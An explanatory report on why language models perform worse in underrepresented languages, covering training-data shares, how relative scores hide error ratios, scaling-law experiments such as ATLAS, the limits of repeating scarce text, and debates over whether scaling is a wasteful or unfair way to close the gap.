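# Whether More Compute Closes AI's Language Gap, and Who Pays to Close It

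## Why AI models work better in some languages than in others

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. These models work best in English and come fairly close to that level in a few dozen other languages. In most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, they make more mistakes, write clumsily or produce nothing usable. The language gap is the difference between a model's score in a language and its score in English on equivalent questions.

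The main reason for the gap is a shortage of text. Developers train models largely on text from the web, which has a great deal of English and very little Yoruba. An underrepresented language (researchers more often write "low-resource") is one with little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it. Tagalog, for example, is underrepresented even though it has some 80 million speakers.

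AI companies have improved their models mostly by scaling, which means increasing model size, training data and computation together. Researchers disagree about whether scaling will also make models work as well in Yoruba as in English, and about whether it is a sensible use of money.

### How a model learns from text

Before training starts, developers settle on a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. Training penalizes the model based on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average penalty over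 a body of text is the loss, and lower is better. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, repeating this over trillions of tokens.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. A common rule of thumb for training is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²² operations. The formula is the same for every language, so a developer who doubles the number of parameters, hoping to improve the model's Swahili, also doubles the training compute for every English token.

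A language's share of the training text matters because training minimizes the average loss over all tokens. Suppose that half of the tokens are English, that 0.01% are in some small language, and that the model starts out equally bad at both. Predicting the small language perfectly would lower the average loss by one part in 10,000, and so would reducing the loss on English by one part in 5,000. Training therefore adjusts the parameters mostly to suit English, even if nobody intends it to.

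Developers can correct for this, up to a point, by repeating the rarer text during training. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that trained existing models further on African languages, pooled three web collections but found only about 258 million tokens of Yoruba, so it repeated the text several times to reach a billion. Repetition gives Yoruba more weight in training but adds no new words or facts.

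Training on one language can also improve a model in another, which researchers call transfer. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic from English text does not have to learn it again from Swahili text. But a model of fixed size has to fit all its languages into the same parameters, and beyond some point each added language makes the model somewhat worse in the others, an effect called the curse of multilinguality. Larger models have more parameters for the languages to share, which is the best reason to expect scaling to help.

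### How uneven the text is

Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Common Crawl describes its data as a primary source for many large language models, usually after others have filtered it. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a project of Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, reports that about 90% of Common Crawl's text is in twenty languages.

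English has by far the largest share of web addresses, at nearly half according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026). Another World Bank report puts the share at 45%, compared with the 19% of the world's people who speak English. The same report gives English 56% of the open datasets on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing AI models and data, and nearly 98% of scientific papers. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows no decline over the past year, with English on 49.2% of websites in August 2025 and 49.5% in August 2026.

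*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) compares two counts from July 2026. English had 49.6% of websites in the W3Techs survey but only 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl. A website with ten thousand pages counts once in the survey and up to ten thousand times in the crawl. Neither source counts tokens, the units a model trains on. Common Crawl's language-identification software also recognises only 160 languages, so pages in the several thousand others are not counted under their own language.

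The amount of text online in a language depends only loosely on how many people speak it. Zamir and colleagues contrast Icelandic, which has few speakers but a strong presence on the web, with Saraiki in Pakistan and Kituba in central Africa, which have millions of speakers but almost no web presence. *FineWeb2* (2025), a cleaned collection of Common Crawl text in more than a thousand languages, contains 3.0 million documents in Icelandic and 2.3 million in Filipino, the standard form of Tagalog. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual models, reports that Tagalog makes up 0.010% of Common Crawl and attributes this to the Philippine internet being mostly in English. A language can therefore have little text online even when many of its speakers use the internet.

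Faroese probably has more text in the FineWeb-2 collection than Yoruba, despite having far fewer speakers. *FineWeb-2-fao*, the Faroese part of the collection, holds 95 million words from an island group with fewer people than a mid-sized town. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, but *AfriqueLLM* counts 90 million tokens for it in the same collection, which probably means fewer than 90 million words.

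### Sorting languages by how much text they have

Zamir and colleagues use the word counts in *FineWeb2* to sort languages into four tiers, and they would choose how to add a language to a model based on its tier. The table shows the tiers with some of the *FineWeb2* counts. Where the table gives no count, the language's placement comes from Zamir and colleagues.

| Tier | Words of text | Examples |
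|---|---|---|
| High | More than 100 billion | Russian (589 billion), Mandarin (544 billion), German (262 billion) |
| Mid | 2 billion to 100 billion | Persian (40 billion), Hindi (11 billion), Bengali (6.2 billion), Urdu (2.7 billion) |
| Low | 5 million to 2 billion | Tamil (1.9 billion), Icelandic (1.7 billion), Swahili (570 million), Amharic (240 million), Chichewa, Māori |
| Extreme-low | Up to 5 million | Inuktitut |

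Only eight languages in the collection reach the high tier. English has a separate collection, which EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* estimates at 11.5 trillion words, about a thousand times as many as Hindi has and twenty thousand times as many as Swahili has.

The researchers who devised these tiers say the boundaries are rough. Icelandic, their example of a well-represented small language, falls just inside the low tier. Other researchers use different boundaries. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, counting those with at least 1% as high-resource and those below 0.1% as low-resource. Under that scheme, Vietnamese is high-resource and Urdu is low-resource, while both are in the mid tier above. The same paper lists Bengali as medium-resource in one place and low-resource in another. A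 finding about "low-resource languages" is hard to interpret without knowing which languages the researchers tested.

A word count also doesn't show what kind of text was counted. In 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in *FineWeb2*, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. Governments are a large source of text for some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces 17.8% of the collection's Uyghur pages and 8.3% of its Turkmen pages to state media, compared with 0.2% of its Chinese pages, where other web content dilutes the state media. A model can learn a lot of grammar from scripture and official news, but not how people talk to a nurse or a bank.

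Persian, by contrast, has plenty of text. It ranks among the top twenty languages on the web, and one public collection alone holds 72.9 billion tokens. Mortazavi and colleagues argue that Persian instead lacks annotation, meaning text that people have labelled for a purpose, such as examples of good and bad answers or test questions in specialist fields. They object to the label "low-resource" because it groups together shortages that need different remedies. Crawling more of the web would do little for Persian, but it might help a lot with Chichewa, the main language of everyday life in Malawi, if more Chichewa text were online.

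### What can go wrong in a language

Understanding a language and writing it are separate abilities, and models are usually worse at writing. Zamir and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on translation between Chichewa and English. The model scored 25.6 into English and 9.7 into Chichewa on BLEU, which measures how closely the words and phrases of a translation match a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of that difference comes from the measure, since BLEU gives no credit for a long Chichewa word with one wrong prefix. The gap is smaller on a second measure that also credits matching strings of letters, with scores of 48.9 into English and 41.1 into Chichewa. Multiple-choice tests, the most common kind, can't detect this gap because the model never has to write a sentence.

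Speech models depend on recordings, and a language with more text doesn't always have more recordings. *WorldSpeech* (2026) lists 2,002 hours of speech in earlier collections for Kinyarwanda, the language of Rwanda, and 373 for Persian, though Persian has far more text on the web. It lists 22 hours for Amharic, 12 for Igbo and none for Inuktitut. People who speak a language but seldom read or write it get little benefit from a better text model until speech works.

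A model can also be fluent in a language but lack information about the place where people speak it. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) treats this as a separate problem and reports that data for languages such as Swahili and Burmese is scarce and represents their speakers' societies poorly. Developers often make up for the shortage with synthetic data, which is text generated by a model, often by machine translation from English. This costs little and supplies vocabulary and grammar, but translated text keeps the subject matter of the English original.

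Using a model also generally costs more in languages other than English, because companies usually charge by the token and most tokenizers split English into fewer tokens. A language's token premium is the ratio of the number of tokens it needs to the number English needs for the same text. Adding parameters to a model doesn't lower this premium if the tokenizer stays the same.

### How to read a score relative to English

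Developers often report the language gap as a percentage of the English score, which can make the increase in errors look much smaller than it is. For example, a hypothetical model might answer 90% of questions correctly in English and reach 87% of that score, or 78.3%, in another language. Its score is 13% lower, but its error rate more than doubles, from 10% to 21.7%.

The better the model is in English, the worse the distortion. With an English score of 50%, the same relative score of 87% would mean only 1.13 times as many errors. At 98% it would mean more than seven times as many. This matters for any claim about progress, because a gap can shrink on one measure while it grows on another, as in these invented scores:

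| | English | Other language | Relative score | Gap in points | Errors for each English error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 45% | 75% | 15 | 1.4 |
| Newer model | 95% | 85% | 89% | 10 | 3.0 |

The newer model is better for everyone, and speakers of the other language have gained more points than English speakers. But they now face three times as many errors as English speakers, up from 1.4 times. The 85% is the relevant figure for judging whether the model has become useful, while a clinic deciding whether the tool is as safe in one language as in the other needs the error ratio in the last column.

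On questions with four options, blind guessing gets 25% right, so a model that scores 90% in English would still reach 28% of that score in a language it didn't understand at all. *FineWeb2* corrects for this by rescaling its test results so that guessing counts as zero. On that scale, the invented model's 87% becomes 82%.

Scaling experiments rely on a measure called loss, which is averaged per token. Tokenizers cut languages into pieces of different sizes, so a loss of 2.0 in Thai and a loss of 2.0 in English do not mean equal skill. A falling loss is informative within one language, but comparing losses across languages is mostly uninformative unless the researchers have corrected for token size.

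### Three separate questions

The dispute about scaling and languages conflates questions that can have different answers. One is whether the gap narrows as models grow, and for which languages and abilities, since reading, writing and speech may not improve at the same rate.

A larger model might perform better in Yoruba and still be a poor use of money, if spending the same amount on better data or further training of a smaller model would have achieved more.

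The last is who pays, which depends on the method. A company that trains a larger model pays for the compute and then tries to recover the cost from customers, who may pay extra if their language has a high token premium. If the method is to record speech or write new text, the cost falls on governments, charities or volunteers, who may not own the results. Few of the countries most affected could do large-scale training at home. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity in June 2025. These countries can rent computing power abroad, as Mahler et al. note, but someone still has to pay for it.

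## Sara Hooker's argument that scaling is a wasteful way to learn rare languages

Sara Hooker is a computer scientist who used to run the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, where she worked on multilingual models. Her argument about scaling comes from an essay on regulation, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). The White House and the European Union had set thresholds for training compute (10²⁶ and 10²⁵ operations) above which a developer would face extra scrutiny. Hooker replied that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, partly because developers use much of it to teach models things that seldom occur in the training data.

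Hooker has since restated her case against scaling in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She writes about rare patterns of every kind, in images as well as text, and languages are only one of her examples. But if a language makes up only 0.01% of the training text, all of its patterns are rare in training, so her argument should apply to it.

### Why common patterns come first

Training reduces the average error and usually shows the model every example about equally often. Common patterns therefore update the parameters in the same direction many times, while rare ones contribute only occasional updates among many unrelated ones. Models learn common patterns early in training, and small models learn them well, but rare patterns require longer training or more parameters. Hooker concludes that most of the gain from a much larger model is better performance on whatever the data underrepresents.

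A toy calculation shows how fast the returns fall. Suppose text contains a million patterns, and the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, which is roughly how word frequencies behave. A model with room for the 1,000 most common patterns would cover 52% of all occurrences. Each doubling of that room would add about five percentage points, all from patterns rarer than those already covered, until the model covered all million after about ten doublings.

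Even the most common words in a small language are rare in the training data. If a word makes up 5% of a language's text, and the language makes up 0.01% of the training data, the word accounts for five tokens in a million (treating each word as one token). If half of the data is English, an English word that occurs once in 100,000 words, or about once in a full-length novel, is just as frequent.

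This part of the argument is fairly uncontroversial. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), a blog post, traces scaling laws to the data, which contain ever rarer features for larger models to pick up. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), from the same blog, compares a model's size to a telescope's aperture and its training length to the exposure time, since increasing either one brings out fainter detail.

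The most direct evidence comes from pruning, in which researchers delete the parameters closest to zero, since these affect the output least, and see what the model can no longer do. In her 2025 lecture *The changing space of optimization*, Hooker cites an image classifier that lost only about 3% of its performance when researchers removed 90% of its parameters. In her own pruning experiments, performance dropped mainly on rare examples. She describes scaling as "an enormous cost to learn a small slice of the distribution".

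Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021), in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, tried this on translation from English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German. They trained a separate model for each language on magazines published by Jehovah's Witnesses, pruned between 50% and 98% of the parameters, and tested the pruned models on sentences common across the magazines and on a random sample. The models kept at least 95% of their BLEU score with up to 80% of their parameters removed. Beyond that, scores dropped sharply, especially on the random sample, which has more unusual sentences.

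On unfamiliar material such as software documentation, however, pruning made the models more robust. The deleted parameters had apparently stored some information specific to the magazines. This matters for the many languages whose online text is mostly scripture, because a larger model may use its extra parameters to memorize the quirks of a single source.

The pruning results support Hooker's mechanism, but they leave two gaps in the argument about languages. First, the rare items in these experiments were unusual sentences within one language, and no model had to fit Yoruba into the same parameters as a huge amount of English. Second, pruning starts from a large model, and the parameters it removes may still have helped the model learn. Ahia and colleagues found that a model pruned by 90% did much better than one that was small from the start, even though the pruned model had fewer parameters.

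### What ten times as much text would take

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 0.01%, or 1.5 billion, are in a small language. The developer wants the model to see ten times as many tokens in that language. The developer could enlarge the whole corpus tenfold in the same proportions, collect 13.5 billion more tokens in that language alone, or repeat the existing text. The table compares these options for a model with 100 billion parameters, using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

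| Method | Extra tokens to train on | New text in the language | Extra compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the whole corpus tenfold | 135 trillion | 13.5 billion tokens | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Collect text in the language | 13.5 billion | 13.5 billion tokens | 8.1 × 10²¹ |
| Repeat the existing text until the model has seen it ten times | 13.5 billion | None | 8.1 × 10²¹ |

Enlarging everything takes 10,000 times as much extra compute as collecting text in the one language. The argument that scaling is wasteful rests mainly on this comparison, and the arithmetic is correct but limited.

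But the table leaves out the cost of obtaining the text. At two tokens per word, 13.5 billion tokens is 6.75 billion words. A person writing 2,000 words a day, 250 days a year, would need 13,500 years to write that much. Collecting it is realistic only where the text already exists, for example in newspaper archives or old broadcasts, and the owners will let developers use it. Enlarging the corpus runs into the same shortage, because crawling more of the web will mostly turn up more English.

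The example also understates the benefits of scaling. It counts only tokens, but developers who scale normally add parameters too, and a larger model can learn more from the same 1.5 billion tokens. It also ignores transfer from other languages and the ways the rest of the 135 trillion tokens would improve the model for everyone else.

### Does scale fail to help, or help at a poor rate?

Critics of scaling sometimes conflate three claims: that scale does not help speakers of rare languages, that it helps them too little for the compute it uses, and that its costs and benefits are unfairly distributed. Hooker's premise is that a larger model improves most on whatever its training data underrepresents. If so, speakers of underrepresented languages have more to gain from larger models than English speakers do, which contradicts the first claim.

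In her 2024 essay, Hooker notes that multilingual models need more compute for each language they add, because of the curse of multilinguality, and warns that a compute threshold could penalize developers who try to serve many languages. Her objection is reasonable. It also supports the case for more compute, because it means that serving many languages well with one model takes a bigger model.

Her comparisons between models seem to point the other way. Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere's research lab, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, an older multilingual model, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters. But the two models also differ in age and training data. By Hooker's count, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years, so a newer model would probably have beaten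 BLOOM at almost any size.

Hooker would not dispute this, since she attributes such upsets to better data and better training methods. One method she lists, citing the Aya 23 paper as an example, is to train a small model on text written by a larger, more capable one. If the small model became good that way, its quality depends partly on the compute used to train the large one. To find out how model size affects performance in a language, researchers have to train small and large models on the same text by the same method, as they do when they fit scaling laws.

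In her lecture Hooker adds newer examples from the same lab. Aya Vision, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed a Llama model with 90 billion across languages that half the world's people speak. Those are mostly large languages, so the result is little evidence of how well small models handle Yoruba. She also concedes that the largest models rank higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Hooker has a commercial interest in the question. She left Cohere and co-founded a start-up, Adaption Labs, which raised $50 million in seed funding, according to a Fortune report cited in the Wikipedia article *Sara Hooker*. Companies that sell access to very large models have a much bigger commercial interest in the opposite view.

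The claim that scale helps at a poor rate is better supported. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) examines the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, but Forethought argues that they have not changed the shape of the curve. These figures describe average loss over a whole body of text, so the curve for a single rare language could be steeper or flatter. Hooker's mechanism suggests that it would keep falling after the curve for English had levelled off.

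The average is also easier to predict than what users care about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the relationship between compute and performance has held over six orders of magnitude of model size. But OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted, and the report takes this as a sign that technical gains may not bring proportionate economic value. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes as models grow, and found predictable scaling only 39% of the time.

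Hooker makes the same complaint in her later essay, calling the results on actual tasks "murky or inconsistent" (quoted in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's blog post). This makes it hard to justify either promising that the next model will be good at Yoruba or being sure that it won't be.

Scaling can still be worthwhile when extra compute reduces a model's loss only slightly. Forethought points out that a model's value may rise much faster than its loss falls. A translation tool that a clinic can trust is worth far more than one that is slightly too unreliable to use, even if their losses are almost the same.

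### The argument that scaling is unfair

*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2025) makes the economic part of this case. Renting the computers to train a large model can cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, more than almost any university can afford. A few firms both fund AI start-ups and sell them computing. Three cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, and start-ups can spend as much as 80–90% of their early funding on cloud computing. If quality in a language depends on scale, then a university in Malawi that wants a better model in Chichewa has to wait for one of these companies to take an interest. Hooker's later essay similarly complains that the belief in scaling has concentrated breakthroughs in wealthy regions.

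Large models are also expensive to run. Varoquaux and colleagues cite measurements showing that general-purpose models use more energy per query than models built for one task, and they estimate that within a few weeks of a model's commercial release, answering queries has used more energy than training did. When a Hausa speaker uses a general-purpose model only to translate, someone has to pay for the extra energy.

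Their evidence is about AI in general, though, not languages. They find that small models do as well as large ones in some cases, including predicting the outcome of epilepsy surgery and analysing tables of business data. Those tasks are narrow, so the finding may not carry over to holding a conversation in Hausa about whatever the user brings up.

Ahia and colleagues give a more specific reason why model size burdens these speakers, which is the price of mobile data. They matched each of 22 languages to the country where most of its speakers live, and found that a gigabyte of mobile data tended to take a larger share of monthly income where the language had less training data. They call the combination of scarce data and scarce computing the low-resource double bind. A small model might run on the user's own phone, whereas a very large one has to run in a data centre and reach the user over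 a costly mobile connection.

The way scaling is measured can also hide who benefits from it. A scaling law tracks one number, averaged over all the test data, so a model could get much worse in a small language without visibly changing that number. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, object to such averages and end by asking "progress for whom?" Reporting results separately for each language would make such a decline visible.

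Diaz and Madaio think a harder problem would remain, because communities disagree about what a good answer is. A larger dataset includes more communities, so any single measure of quality is more likely to conflict with what some of them want. They suggest letting communities choose the measures, and judging a model by how well it meets the standards of the group it serves worst.

Diaz and Madaio ran no experiment, and the studies they cite of larger models doing worse looked at things such as truthfulness and toxic language. Their paper therefore gives a reason to check whether speakers of a given language benefit from scale, but no evidence that they don't. Languages are also an easier case than most. Diaz and Madaio acknowledge that remedies for the curse of multilinguality rely on a known list of languages with a measure for each, and that no such list exists for communities in general.

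### The case for one large model

Computer scientist Rich Sutton makes the classic argument for compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he found that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helped for a while, until a simpler method with far more computation overtook it. In 1997, search on special hardware beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used expert knowledge of words and the sounds that make them up. By this reasoning, a general model would overtake a system whose builders spent years writing rules for Chichewa prefixes.

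But collecting Chichewa text is different from writing rules for the language. Sutton objects to building people's ideas about how language works into programs, and he gives "huge training sets" part of the credit for modern speech recognition. In Go, one of the board games he discusses, a program can generate as much experience as its computers can handle by playing against itself, because the rules determine who wins. But a language model can't learn what Chichewa speakers call a blood test if the phrase is nowhere in its training data, however much computation it uses.

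Sutton attributes the success of compute to its falling price, but Varoquaux and colleagues reply that companies have also been spending more and more on it. They say the size of large models was doubling every five months, while the price of memory had hardly moved in a decade. If they are right, anyone who plans to wait for cheaper chips is also depending on someone to spend more money.

A better argument for scale is that one general model spreads its cost over every language and task. If a company spends $500 million to train a model and a billion people use it, the cost is 50 cents per person, whatever language they speak. A separate model for a language with a million users would have to cost no more than $500,000 to match that. It would probably also be worse at arithmetic, medicine and programming, since it would have much less text to learn from.

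Much of the waste in the earlier example disappears if improvement in a small language is a by-product of scaling done for other reasons. Training on 135 trillion extra tokens would be an absurd way to obtain 13.5 billion in one small language, but companies enlarge their models to win customers who mostly write in English and other large languages. Any improvement in the small language costs them almost nothing extra. Hooker's objection is therefore much stronger against a government or charity that would buy compute to help a language than against a company that was going to scale anyway. Speakers of the small language still have little influence over the by-product, because the company decides when the next model comes out, what it costs to use and whether anyone tests it in their language.

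Hooker's alternative to scaling is to change what the model trains on. If developers use text in the proportions they find it, the model has to train on a great many common examples to learn from a few rare ones. Hooker proposes using existing models to generate more of the rare kinds, which takes far less compute than enlarging everything. For a rare language, this works only if some model can already write the language well. A model that writes clumsy Chichewa will produce large amounts of poor text, and Chichewa speakers would then have to correct it or write new text themselves, which is slow work that somebody has to pay for.

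## The ATLAS experiments on what compute buys each language

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes on the same collection of text to isolate the effect of size. Their 774 training runs, with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, make up the largest public study of scaling across languages. The text came from MADLAD-400, a cleaned selection from Common Crawl in more than 400 languages. They measured loss in 48 of these languages and corrected it for differences between tokenizers, so the results are roughly comparable across languages.

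Some models trained on a single language, some on two in equal parts, and others on four or more, up to the whole collection. Five of the nine authors work at Google and Longpre was a student researcher there, so Google presumably paid for the computing. A typical run in the two-language experiments trains a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. One high-end AI chip would need roughly two weeks for that, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Well over a hundred of the runs used models of that size.

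### A formula for the loss in one language

The main result is a scaling law for the loss in a single language:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D_eff is the effective amount of training text, in tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The researchers adjust E, A, B and the exponents α and β until the formula matches the training runs as closely as possible.

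A/N^α is a penalty for having too few parameters, and B/D_eff^β is a penalty for having too little text. Because the formula adds the two, enlarging the model reduces only the first, so the data penalty for a language with little text stays the same however large the model becomes.

The table gives some fitted values for models trained on one language, with a tokenizer made for that language. In these fits, α and β are equal.

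| Language | Unique tokens in the collection | E | α and β | Cut in a penalty from ten times the parameters or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.67 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.52 | 0.39 | 59% |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.00 | 0.26 | 45% |

Longpre and colleagues conclude that languages benefit at similar rates from extra parameters and text until the text runs out. Swahili, the apparent exception, has a fitted loss floor (E) of zero, which can't be right because it would mean that a good enough model could predict every Swahili word with certainty. There was probably too little Swahili text to estimate the floor and the exponent separately, and a higher floor would have come with a higher exponent.

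D_eff has three parts. Text in the language itself counts in full. Three other languages each get their own weight, so if Spanish had a weight of 0.1 for Catalan, ten tokens of Spanish would count as much as one of Catalan. The researchers got a better fit by choosing the three languages that most often appeared alongside the language in the training mixtures than by choosing its close relatives. All remaining languages share a single weight.

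An earlier law, proposed by He, Benhaim and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, left out this influence from other languages. They grouped 23 languages into five families and proposed that the loss in a family depends only on that family's share of the training text. Longpre and colleagues tested both laws on runs they hadn't used for fitting. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. On the largest models, ATLAS scored 0.89 and the earlier law −0.65. On new mixtures of languages, ATLAS scored 0.82 and the earlier law 0.70, but ATLAS scored only 0.66 when all the other languages shared one weight. A model's loss in a language therefore depends on which other languages the model trains on, as well as how much text they have. These scores are averages over eight languages,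 of which only Swahili is underrepresented.

### The ceiling on repeated text

ATLAS discounts text that the model has already seen. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on D tokens in total, more than one full pass, the effective amount is:

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

D/U is the number of passes over the text, so D/U − 1 is the number of repeats. The constant λ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. With a small λ, the first repeat is worth almost as much as new text, and each later one is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. As the number of repeats grows, the exponential term shrinks to zero, and the effective amount approaches a ceiling of U(1 + 1/λ).

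*ATLAS* gives no value of λ for Swahili or Hindi. The formula simplifies one from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models on English web text and estimated the constant corresponding to 1/λ at about 15. If that estimate holds for Swahili, the language's ceiling is 16 times its 770 million unique tokens.

| Passes over the Swahili text | Tokens trained on | Equivalent in new text |
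|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 billion | 0.77 billion |
| 4 | 3.1 billion | 2.9 billion |
| 16 | 12.3 billion | 8.1 billion |
| 100 | 77 billion | 12.3 billion |
| No limit | No limit | 12.3 billion |

Repeating text a few times works almost as well as adding new text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model with 8.7 billion parameters ended with only 0.5% more loss after four passes over a quarter of the text than after one pass over all of it. But going from 16 passes to 100 takes six times as much compute and increases the effective text by only about half. Even with the most that repetition can add, Swahili has the equivalent of 0.4% of the English text in the collection.

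Beyond the ceiling, only a larger model, transfer from other languages or new text can lower the loss. The fitted Swahili formula gives a rough estimate of how much a larger model or new text would lower it. The baseline in the table is a model with a billion parameters, trained on repeated text almost to the ceiling, and the estimates exclude transfer.

| Swahili model | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
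| 1 billion parameters | 0.87 |
| 10 billion parameters | 0.74 |
| 100 billion parameters | 0.67 |
| Unlimited parameters | 0.59 |
| 1 billion parameters, ten times as much Swahili text | 0.61 |

Training a model ten times larger would take the same compute as training the original model on ten times as much text, if both models repeat their text equally often. The extra text lowers the loss twice as much as the larger model does, and nearly as much as a model of unlimited size would. These numbers are illustrative, since they rely on an English value for λ and on that impossible floor of zero, and the larger models are outside the range of the experiments. They also leave out the cost of finding ten times as much Swahili text.

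For some languages, text is so much scarcer than compute that wasting compute hardly matters. Muennighoff and colleagues experimented with 100 million unique tokens, about as much as a filtered web collection had for Basque or Punjabi. They started from the model that makes the best use of compute for a single pass, which has only 7 million parameters. With 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes, they cut the loss by more than half. This took about 7,000 times as much compute, but one modern chip could still do it in less than a day.

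### When repetition does harm

In the ATLAS formula, the benefit of extra passes over the same text can fall to zero but not below it. Real models do get worse with too many passes, because they start to memorize the text and predict new text less well. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens of web text. A model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes, while one with 2 billion did best after about four. After 32 passes, the models with 1 and 2 billion parameters were worse than models of the same size that had seen the text only once.

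Chai and Xiong also estimated the best way to use a fixed supply of text. With 500 million unique tokens, somewhat less than Swahili has in MADLAD-400, they predicted the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for about five passes over the text. Within the range they tested, any further compute increased the loss, whether used for more parameters or more passes.

Such a strict limit on scaling probably doesn't apply to most small languages. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters close to zero and makes memorizing harder, and they say using it would reduce the harm from repetition. Their models also trained only on the repeated text, whereas developers of multilingual models mix a small language with others that have plenty of new text.

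### Adding English when text is scarce

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, tested such mixtures in more than 2,000 training runs at Apple. In many runs, they simulated scarcity by limiting German to as few as 50 million tokens while leaving English unlimited. A model could train on the scarce text 15 to 20 times before its loss in German began to rise. Runs with French and Swahili gave similar results. New English text seems to keep the model from merely memorizing the German.

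Larger models started to memorize sooner, but they reached a lower loss before they did, so scaling kept helping at least up to the largest model, which had 805 million parameters. But the developer has to adjust the training mixture to the size of the model. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share of German in the training text was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million.

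In a separate experiment in the same study, the researchers compared training on the best 1% of English documents, repeated many times, with training on a larger set of slightly lower quality. After 30 billion tokens, the larger set gave a lower loss, 2.33 compared with 2.80. If this carries over to small languages, developers who filter their text as strictly as they filter English will throw away too much.

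How much of a language's training text English can replace depends on the language. In *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 250 million tokens of German and made the other 95% of its training data English. On six tests translated into German, it did about as well as a model trained on 5 billion tokens of German alone, or 10 billion if the English came from a collection of educational web pages. In tests of eight languages, the educational English text helped in the five Indo-European ones, such as French and Spanish, but not in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. For Japanese, adding Chinese text worked better than adding English.

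Seto and colleagues also doubled the model from 1.3 billion parameters to 2.7 billion. The larger model was only slightly better with 250 million tokens of German, but the improvement was about twice as large with a billion tokens. The benefit of a larger model therefore depended on how much text the language had. In mC4, an older web collection, about 40 languages had less than a billion tokens.

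In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of scaling with and without English data. They limited the Arabic data to 200 million tokens and trained models with 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters, some on Arabic alone and some on Arabic and English. They tested the models on school science questions, where random guessing would score 25%. The Arabic-only models improved from 29.7% to 31.1% as their size increased almost tenfold, and reached only 32.3% even with careful tuning at each size. At the largest size, adding English raised the score by another 6.3 percentage points.

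Adding English lowered loss as much as having two to three times as much Arabic text would. It raised test scores as much as having 2 to 13 times as much would, with the highest multiples at the largest sizes. Jeha and colleagues attribute the difference to science that the model learns from English text and that 200 million tokens of Arabic don't contain. This knowledge barely affects loss on ordinary Arabic text. Since ATLAS measures only loss, it may understate how much speakers of a small language gain from a large multilingual model.

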